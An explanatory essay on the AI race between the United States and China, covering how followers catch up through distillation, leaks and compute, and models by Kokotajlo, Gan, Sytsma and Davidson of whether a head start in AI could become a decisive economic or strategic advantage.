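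Every model to top Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Yet Caixin Global (2026) reported that the two countries' best models had nearly reached parity, citing a gap of 2.7 per cent in Stanford University's AI Index. A small gap in scores can still represent months of progress. Qwen3.7-Max scored only 5 per cent below GPT-5.5 Pro, but the leading American models took about seven months to climb from that score to GPT-5.5 Pro's.

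The leading laboratories have drawn closer together since 2023, but open models have recently fallen slightly further behind. Epoch AI measured the average lag of open models at three months and 7 points in October 2025, and at four months and 8 points in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might now fall up to nine months behind.

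### How followers have caught up

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of a follower catching up, and OpenAI's earlier disclosures seem to have helped. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and announced that the model got better as it used more computation for reasoning. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, with results broadly similar to o1's.

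Rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement that a method existed, which helped them less than learning the method itself would have. Suppose there are ten plausible approaches, each takes a month to test, and only one works. A team testing them in random order will need five and a half months on average, while a follower who knows which one works needs one month. If the follower knows only that one of them works, it still has to search, but it can justify hiring more people and is less likely to give up after four failures.

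DeepSeek then published its method and results in a paper on R1. It had given a model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and rewarded correct solutions. DeepSeek reported that this training alone raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. It also let anyone download the finished model, so rivals no longer had to guess how such a system might work. Published research had helped OpenAI too, since its GPT models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers described in 2017.

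A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation. The R1 paper compared two ways of improving the same mid-sized model from Alibaba. The model scored 47 per cent on the mathematics competition after practising on problems by itself, and 73 per cent after learning from worked solutions that R1 had written. The second method also took less computing power.

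OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, meaning trained on their outputs. DeepSeek later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning, though it acknowledged that its training data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The dispute makes it hard to know how much of its R1 model DeepSeek worked out independently. Alpaca is a clearer case of distillation. Stanford researchers built this small chatbot for less than $600 in 2023 by training a Meta model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. A follower that relies only on distillation gets closer to the model it copies but will always be behind it.

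Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees, including people who had led the work on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic later ended GPT-4's year in the lead. In 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. The following year, Meta's Muse Spark was about six months behind the leader. Money and chips also helped, so it is impossible to say how much of either company's progress came from what its staff had learned at OpenAI.

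There is less evidence that theft has closed a gap. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers while he was working with Chinese firms. Those secrets concerned chips and the software that runs them, not a finished model. In 2023 someone posted online a Meta language model that the company was sharing only with approved researchers. The Stanford team used the same model for Alpaca, but had obtained it legitimately. The model was well below the state of the art, so the leak did not give anyone the lead.

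Chinese developers have also depended on American chips and models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, reports that they have used smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of American models. In November 2026, the US government and American AI companies moved to cut off all three.

### Chips and secrecy

The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap between models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to computers, and Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated the site's computing power to be equivalent to that of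 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of AI computing power.

This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye's 90 per cent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, but no Chinese site they examined came close to Colossus 2.

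By Epoch AI's figures, the world's largest data centre had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and the record has since doubled every seven months. Huawei's Horinger data centre was about that size in November 2026, which put it about 27 months behind the record, although Chinese models were only about seven months behind the leading models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still fewer than Colossus 1 had in February 2025.

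Comparing single sites exaggerates the gap between the United States and China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that in 2027 the total AI computing power in the United States will be about six or seven times what Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. China is mainly short of AI chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the electrical capacity of data centres of every kind at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China.

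Export controls are a large part of the reason, because they restrict the chips China can buy and the equipment and parts it needs to make its own. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but think it unlikely to catch Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

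Chinese companies have been able to get around the chip controls by renting computing power. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the data centre is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters now also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

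Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to the licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, would double the ratio in 2027 from six to twelve. By 2030 it could be between five and seventeen, depending on how many chips China can make. If the US government instead lets Chinese firms rent computing power through American cloud companies, the ratio falls to between three and five. Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two is most likely.

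Followers have so far used much less computing power than the leaders to reach similar performance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 about eight months after GPT-5 came out, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much computation to train its model. Better algorithms could explain perhaps a factor of two of that difference, and help from rivals' discoveries and outputs might explain some of the rest. But the true difference may be smaller, because Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative and Kaplan has said that outsiders have typically overestimated the training compute of Claude models.

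Secrecy can preserve a lead more easily than export controls can. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition as well as safety. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment likewise kept useful findings from its rivals. A few sentences about which experiments worked could save a rival months, and export controls on chips cannot stop that information from spreading.

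Unreleased models make the true gaps hard to measure. Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate how far open models lag, because the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best work. If an American developer uses a model internally for three months before selling it, while a Chinese developer publishes its model as soon as it is ready, a visible gap of seven months is really ten. The public tie between Anthropic and OpenAI is good evidence of a real tie only if both companies hold their models back for about the same time, so that the delays cancel out.

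### When AI does most of the research

Several of these ways of catching up would work less well if AI took over the research. A company that relied on automated researchers might keep its best one for itself, leaving rivals no outputs to copy. It would publish less if each discovery helped it find the next. Fewer people would understand the latest methods and be able to take them to another company.

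Chips would also matter more once AIs did the research. Suppose one side has six times as many chips as the other but the same number of human researchers. By Tadepalli's formula, its software improves about 2.2 times as fast (6^0.45). If equally capable AIs do the research on both sides, six times the chips also provide six times the labour, and software improves six times as fast. With twelve times the chips, software improves 3.1 times as fast with human researchers and 12 times as fast with AI researchers. These numbers are too high because the formula leaves out duplicated work and the chips each side uses to serve customers, but the advantage would still grow once AIs did the research.

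Rhodium Group describes a political dispute over the same point. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls argue that the United States has months to use its lead in computing power before AI can build its successors without people. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, treats such AI as another step in normal development and argues that tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner. Rhodium Group's estimates allow for both effects, since strict enforcement widens the gap in 2027 but a rapid expansion of Chinese chipmaking could narrow it to five to one by 2030.

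Followers would keep some advantages. They would still learn from a rival's success that a method exists, and their own automated researchers could search for it much faster than people could. A leader that wanted revenue from its best model would have to let customers see its output. Theft might become more valuable than ever, because a thief who copied the model would have all of the leader's automated researchers. But a thief with a sixth of the leader's chips could run only a sixth as many copies.

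## Does a head start grow or fade when there is no sudden jump?

Even if AI never makes a sudden jump, a leader could win if its existing lead became more valuable as everyone's progress sped up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting project AI 2027, made this argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He was answering people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with so many competitors that none could get far ahead. He accepted their forecast of smooth progress but still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

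### Why three years might be enough

Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete a decade or so later. If progress were ten times as fast, a three-year lead might be decisive, because three years would bring as much change as thirty did then. At a hundred times the pace, a lead of about four months might be enough.

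No country got thirty years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo attributed this to leaks. Britain passed laws to keep its new machinery at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He expected an AI company to guard its secrets better, because it has far fewer people than a national economy and would have to keep them for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years to catch up.

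Kokotajlo argued that a project can pull ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because it can also use everyone else's published work. Suppose that in one year the world publishes 90 new ideas, the leader finds 10 more that it keeps secret, and the runner-up finds and keeps 8. The leader has gained 100 ideas and the runner-up 98, so the lead has grown even though the leader discovered only a small fraction of its new ideas itself.

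The claim about thirty years is hard to test. Kokotajlo imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in the world of 1910 and overwhelming it. A reader objected that German tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industries of 1910 could not have supplied them. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered western Europe before that happened. An AI company that was years ahead in software might have a similar problem if it had to buy its chips and electricity from others.

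### Ideas and months

Kokotajlo later described what he called a big mistake in the argument, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas, which is a kind of capability lead, with one measured in clock time.

Suppose that everyone gains 100 ideas a year and that the leader has 300 ideas its rival lacks. The rival needs three years to catch up with where the leader is now. If everyone's progress then speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs only about four months, even though the leader's advantage is still 300 ideas. METR estimated a doubling of pace for Anthropic, and if the rival sped up as much, it would need eighteen months.

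Whether a lead in clock time lasts depends on what causes the speedup. Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, as a lead in capability would, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

He thought it more realistic that a leader would get most of its new ideas from public sources. If 90 per cent of them are public, then after the tenfold speedup the leader gains 900 public ideas a year and finds 100 of its own. If its rival gains the same 900 and finds 80 of its own, the leader's advantage grows from 300 ideas to 320 in a year. But the rival is now gaining 980 ideas a year, so it is still only about four months behind.

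One reader asked whether the ability to dominate others depends on ideas rather than months. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". But counting ideas does not make the original argument work. If the leader needs the equivalent of thirty years' progress at the old pace, it has 320 of the 3,000 ideas it needs, or four months of the three years, which is about a tenth either way. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

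The same correction applies to the claim that, at ten times the old pace, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of old progress. This is true only if the follower is still three months behind after the speedup. If shared discoveries caused the speedup, the lag would shrink to about nine days.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a widespread belief that once AI does the research, any gap in capability "could only grow over time". This is true of Kokotajlo's cars when there is no wind, if the gap is measured as distance. It need not hold if the follower can learn from the leader or if both benefit from the same public research.

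### What survives the correction

Kokotajlo still believed that a thirty-year lead had been enough for a decisive advantage in the past, and that leads of a few months to three years are fairly common in technology. He also thought that a company doing about 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain such an advantage. He did not derive the 30 per cent from his model, but the reasoning behind it is sound, because a company that does more of the research itself depends less on advances that also help its rivals.

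Countries are in a better position than companies to do this, because a government can tax a whole economy to pay for a secret project and does not need customers. A company that refuses to sell its inventions gives up revenue, while its competitors trade with one another and spend the proceeds on more chips. Christiano argued that a company could not have more computing power than everyone else combined unless it already accounted for a large share of the world's spending. But he agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress sped up.

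Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight a government if it could gain control of one. The company's size would then matter less, but this argument is about politics, and his model of ideas does not support it.

He also thought that spying and leaks would not speed up as much as research. For example, staff would still change jobs at roughly the usual rate, even if each knew about ten times as many new discoveries. He was unsure whether this would offset the automatic shrinking of leads measured in clock time, but tentatively predicted that a decisive advantage was more likely with AI than with earlier technologies.

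### How fast secrets leak

A formula from the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, helps to show how much leaks matter. Suppose that the leader advances by ν units a month and the follower's own research advances by *a* units. The follower also closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. The wider the gap, the more there is to learn, so the gap eventually settles at

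(ν − *a*) ÷ δ.

If the leader advances by 10 units a month, the follower advances by 4 through its own research, and the follower learns 10 per cent of the gap each month, the gap settles at 60 units. The follower then learns 6 units a month, which makes up for its slower research. It stays six months behind, since the leader takes six months to advance 60 units. The next table changes these assumptions.

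| Change | Gap settles at | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 units | 6 months |
| Follower's own research is half as fast | 80 units | 8 months |
| Leaks are half as fast | 120 units | 12 months |
| Both sides' research is 10 times as fast | 600 units | 6 months |
| Research and leaks are both 10 times as fast | 60 units | 18 days |

In this example, the leader gains more by halving the leaks than by halving its rival's research. If research speeds up tenfold and leaks do not, the leader eventually has the same six-month lead but ten times the capability lead, much as Kokotajlo first expected.

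This result would take time to appear, though. Just after the speedup, the capability gap is still 60 units, but the lag drops to 18 days. The lag recovers to three months after half a year and to a little over four months after a full year. In a takeoff that lasted only a year, the lag would be shorter than at the start for most of that time, even though the capability gap would be growing.

In Gan's own example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because there would be less and less left to learn. Gan chose these values to fit a scenario by the AI Futures Project rather than measuring them. If both countries paused research while their computing power kept growing, a follower that secretly resumed would catch up faster the longer the pause had lasted.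 It would need twelve months to close the same gap at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

Secrecy may also slow down the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) simulates groups of three developers in which each improvement helps to produce more. When the developers shared little, the gaps between them gradually widened. When they shared a lot, their improvements reinforced one another in a process that no developer could have sustained alone. The developers who shared took 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, despite putting 20 per cent less effort into research, while the first of the secretive ones took 6.1 years. Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration, but the simulation includes a disadvantage of secrecy that Kokotajlo's model leaves out. If rivals respond to a leader's secrecy by becoming secretive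 too, the leader loses access to their discoveries.

### RAND's model of economic feedback

A follower can match the leader's AI and still fall behind if it uses the technology less or cannot afford the hardware to run it. Tobias Sytsma modelled this possibility for the research organisation RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot restore the balance.

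The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, with three main gaps between them. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap is how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI, and the hardware gap is how much more computing capacity the leader has. These gaps can widen because better AI encourages wider use, which provides experience and data for improving the AI. Better AI and wider use also raise income, which pays for hardware. Imitation, saturated markets and the follower's own investment can narrow the gaps.

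Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the blocs. A gap of 0 means that they are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. When hardware is plentiful and any initial outside advantage has faded, the technology gap Δx and the deployment gap Δz change each year as follows:

change in Δx = λx × Δx + β × Δz

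change in Δz = ρ × Δx + λz × Δz

The number λx is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. It is negative if imitation closes the gap, and at −0.14 the gap would halve in about five years. It is positive if having better AI lets the leader improve its AI faster than its rival can, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion. λz is the effect of the deployment gap on itself, and it is always negative in his simulations. The other two numbers connect the gaps: β is the extent to which wider use improves technology, and ρ is the extent to which better technology widens use.

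When λx is negative too, a lead keeps growing only if

βρ > λxλz.

To see why, suppose the technology gap is held at 1. Better technology then adds ρ a year to the deployment gap, which grows until it loses as much as it gains, at a size of ρ ÷ |λz| (the bars mean the minus sign is dropped). A deployment gap of that size adds βρ ÷ |λz| a year to the technology gap, while imitation removes |λx|. The technology gap grows if the addition is larger than the loss, which is the condition above.

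### A lead that grows and a lead that fades

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9. Then βρ is 0.81, far more than λxλz, which is 0.04. If the two gaps start equal, each grows at a rate of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 per year and doubles in about a year. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling a gap squares the leader's advantage. If the leader's AI starts 1.1 times as good as its rival's, it will be about 1.2 times as good after one year, 2.1 times after three and more than 20 times after five.

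Now let λx and λz both be −0.25, with β at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1. Then βρ is only 0.005, well below the 0.0625 needed to sustain the lead, so the lead fades. A leader whose AI starts twice as good and twice as widely used as its rivals' has AI 1.4 times as good after four years and 1.1 times as good after ten. The leader still gains from the experience that wider use brings, but rivals catch up faster than that experience adds to the lead.

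Sytsma uses these values in two illustrative scenarios, which he calls a development flywheel and a scaling wall, but his versions also include hardware limits. The growing lead would soon reach those limits because the leader would want to deploy AI faster than it could build data centres. With his hardware values for that scenario, and capital that adjusts quickly, the gaps would eventually double about every four and a half years instead of every year.

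A shortage of hardware can also protect the leader. The leader's higher income pays for more data centres, which allow wider use of AI, and the resulting experience improves the AI and raises income again. The follower also needs data centres but has less money to build them. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat, and it can work even when the technology itself spreads fairly freely.

### Four thousand simulated races

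Nobody knows the values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader an initial advantage lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and tried both fast and slow adjustment of capital. Between 20 and 24 per cent of runs converged, meaning the gaps tended to close. Between 39 and 62 per cent reached a hundredfold difference in income within twenty years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

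In the remaining runs, the gap tended to grow but stayed below a hundredfold. After twenty years, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower. This counts as divergence in the model, but the follower might not consider it a defeat.

A longer head start made large gaps more common. With fast capital, 46 per cent of runs reached a hundredfold gap after a three-month head start and 62 per cent after a two-year one. The share of runs that converged barely changed, because in the equations the λs, β and the other fixed values determine whether a gap grows or shrinks, and the head start sets only its initial size.

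Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold, 1,942 (96 per cent) had an intelligence explosion. The hardware moat accounted for 80 of the others, and wider use without a hardware shortage for the remaining two. A shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to reach a hundredfold of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

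Sytsma then restarted these 2,024 runs from the moment the leader became five times as rich, and let the follower respond. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

| Policy and strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
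|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When there was an intelligence explosion and the policy failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, even strong denial delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. Strong denial worked better if the follower started before the leader was five times as rich, preventing about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps caused by an intelligence explosion.

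Denial policies do poorly with an intelligence explosion partly because Sytsma assumed they would be weak. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06. If λx is 0.25, even strong denial leaves it at 0.19, and the technology gap is still self-reinforcing. A policy that could stop the leader's automated research would do much better. But Sytsma does not explain how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could deny the leader chips, so the results without an intelligence explosion may be too optimistic.

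### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from the range −0.30 to 0.50. About 62 per cent of that range is above zero, so in most runs he assumed that a technology lead reinforces itself, and all of those runs diverge. The finding that most leads grow is therefore largely a result of the range he chose.

An even draw should produce about 2,500 runs with a positive λx and 1,500 with a negative one. Roughly 78 per cent of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 per cent of those with a negative λx. More than half of the runs with a negative λx converged, and most of the rest diverged slowly.

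A reader who accepted Sytsma's other ranges but thought a technology lead had a 10 per cent chance of being self-reinforcing would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent. Raising that 10 per cent to 50 would raise the chance of a hundredfold gap to about 42 per cent. Across all 4,000 runs, 51 per cent produced such a gap. The model is therefore more useful for working out what a belief about λx implies than for deciding what to believe about it.

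The upper limit for λx is also questionable, because it makes large gaps grow much faster than the estimate it is based on. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated researchers might speed up software progress. He assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of a bloc's AI and that a quarter of the speedup persists as a gap, which would add about 0.5 to the gap each year. But λx multiplies the existing gap, so a λx of 0.5 adds 0.5 a year only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's AI is 2.7 times as good. When the leader's AI is 20 times as good, the gap is 3 and the same λx adds 1.5 a year.

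The evidence for the other feedbacks is even thinner. Sytsma sampled β and ρ uniformly between 0 and 1, and says that such effects have no empirical precedent. OpenAI's record is weak evidence against a very high β, since Anthropic caught up despite the data OpenAI gained from ChatGPT's popularity. But a country could still learn more from using AI in its factories and hospitals than a company learns from a chatbot.

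Another limitation is that the feedbacks never weaken as the gap grows. A follower with AI a thousand times worse than the leader's closes the same proportion of the logarithmic gap each year as a follower that is nearly level, although it has far more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, many of the runaway leads would settle at a very large but finite size. In the case with β and ρ at 0.9, if λx and λz each fell by a further 0.1 for every unit of the gap, the gap would stop growing at 7, with the leader's AI about 1,100 times as good as the follower's.

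The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers in every job and always does what its operators intend. Its incomes are per person, so if a follower had four times the leader's population and its people were a hundred times poorer, its total income would be a twenty-fifth of the leader's. Sytsma also stresses that an economic lead does not by itself let anyone coerce others.

His two blocs have no allies and no other countries to trade with. In reality, a follower could pool its chips and research with others, or buy AI from a third country that was closer to the leader. Other countries could also help restrict the leader's supplies, which would make denial more realistic than it is for a poor follower acting alone. If the leader began with a quarter of world output and its main rival with a fifth, the model would leave out more than half of the world economy.

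## Could one country or company outgrow the rest of the world?

To dominate by growth alone, a country would have to outgrow all the others combined. A country with a quarter of world output could leave its main rival far behind and still be smaller than the rest of the world. Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could grow that much in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If so, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it.

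### Why the larger economy might pull away

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow by 3 per cent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects AGI to change this once it can also do physical work through robots. A country can't manufacture people, but it could manufacture robots and chips. More output would then pay for more workers, who would produce more output and do more research. He thinks growth would keep getting faster as economies got larger, which economists call superexponential growth. His example is the equation

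*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is the time in years and *k* sets the strength of the effect. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose the world consists of two blocs that neither trade nor learn from each other. One starts with 0.6 of world output and the other with 0.4, and *k* is 1/18 per year.

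| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share | Larger bloc's yearly growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 3.3% |
| 15 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 67% | 6.7% |
| 24 | 3.00 | 0.86 | 78% | 17% |
| 27 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 86% | 33% |
| 29.7 | 60.00 | 1.18 | 98% | 333% |

The formula must fail before year 30, when it gives the larger bloc infinite output. A real economy would first run short of energy or materials, or reach the limits of technology. But the larger economy could pull far ahead without growth getting anywhere near infinite. At 3 per cent growth, a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both later speed up until they double every two years, and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

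The lead in years does not grow. The smaller bloc in the table reaches 0.6, where the larger one started, in year 15 and stays 15 years behind, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars. If both blocs had to stop growing at 60 units, the smaller one would reach that limit in year 44.7 and the two would be equal.

### Trade and foreign suppliers

Countries that trade share in one another's growth, so Davidson accepts that the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of a country. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If all other countries traded freely with each other but not with it, their bloc would start with 75 per cent of output and grow faster. With the same value of *k*, the American share would fall below 5 per cent within 22 years. So a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest by itself.

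Davidson finds it plausible that leading in AI would give the United States more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 per cent to 8 per cent. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's, and an eightfold rise in that ratio would give the United States 73 per cent of the total. The same rise would give China two thirds. The comparison is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it far short of half.

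An alliance could start with more than half of world output. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 per cent. Without Australia, their share would be 49 per cent, though his list leaves out some allies, such as South Korea.

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, makes machines for printing advanced chips that the United States could not quickly replace. Davidson imagines that the United States already produces more than half of world output and that ending trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. Because all countries would shrink equally, the United States would keep its share and could still outgrow the rest. Recovering from such a loss would take about 37 years at 3 per cent growth, but only 19 months in an economy that doubled every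 year. The United States might also threaten to stop trading to negotiate better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

His example relies on everyone losing equally. Suppose the United States had 60 per cent of world output and its output fell by two-thirds, while that of the other countries, which could still trade with one another, only halved. The two sides would then produce the same amount, and the United States would have given up its lead.

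### Keeping the technology at home

Davidson is most uncertain about how technology would spread from the leader to other countries. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for much of the late twentieth century. A leader could guard its discoveries more closely, but it would struggle to stop foreigners from buying a robot and taking it apart.

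The US government might also have trouble stopping its own companies from selling AI services abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by working with them. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation and the government could tax their output. If several AI companies competed for the contract, the German firm might keep most of the profit. Such a sale makes both firms richer, but it spreads knowledge and lowers the American share of future output. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban many such sales and accept that some customers would turn to Chinese AI.

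If human engineers had to copy the leader's inventions, they could fall far behind, but followers who could buy AI as good as the leader's should be able to copy faster too. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect rapid industrial growth to start after the intelligence explosion and to proceed more slowly than it. Followers might therefore get comparable AI while the leader is still building its factories.

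A coalition that outgrew everyone else would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. In Davidson's example, 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc. Davidson replies that they might take the risk anyway, use AI to make binding commitments, or share an ideology that gives them no reason to split. The risk is lower for a single country, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

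The reply is less convincing for the alliance he has in mind. By his figures, the United States and Canada produce more than half of the alliance's output, so they could later outgrow Europe, Japan and Australia. A shared belief in democracy might prevent that, but the smaller members' future would depend on it.

Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led alliance that extends its controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in one country might also manage it, using obedient AIs to help control trade. In either case, the leader would have to deny other countries technology they wanted to buy, which makes this route less peaceful than it first sounds.

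### Weak links

The argument also needs growth far faster than any country at the technological frontier has ever had, and many economists doubt that AI will bring it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, compare the tasks in an economy to the links of a chain. If every task is essential, then unlimited amounts of one still leave output limited by the others. Suppose that machines become infinitely good at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, and that nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

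(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work at about a third of the economy. With their preferred σ of 0.3, automating it perfectly would raise output by less than a fifth. The result is sensitive to σ, since output would rise by half at 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75.

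In the full model by Charles Jones and a fellow economist, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones stresses that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that hold back overall output. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes its title from that conclusion.

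Another economist, Benjamin Jones, raised further doubts in a review of Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth. At 30 per cent growth a year, people would be about 700 times richer after 25 years. All of history has made Americans about 100 times richer than the minimum a person needs to survive. Firms would have to replace their equipment every few years, and the owners and workers who lost out would try to stop them. More machines don't always help, either. Extra self-driving cars won't get anyone across town faster and may cause traffic jams. An AI that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for somebody to build one.

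Davidson answered that average income would rise a hundredfold if everyone could live like people who now spend $1 million a year. That rise would take about 18 years at 30 per cent annual growth and would not depend on inventing new goods. He also thought it would need little new infrastructure, but this is harder to believe because so many large houses and private aircraft would be needed.

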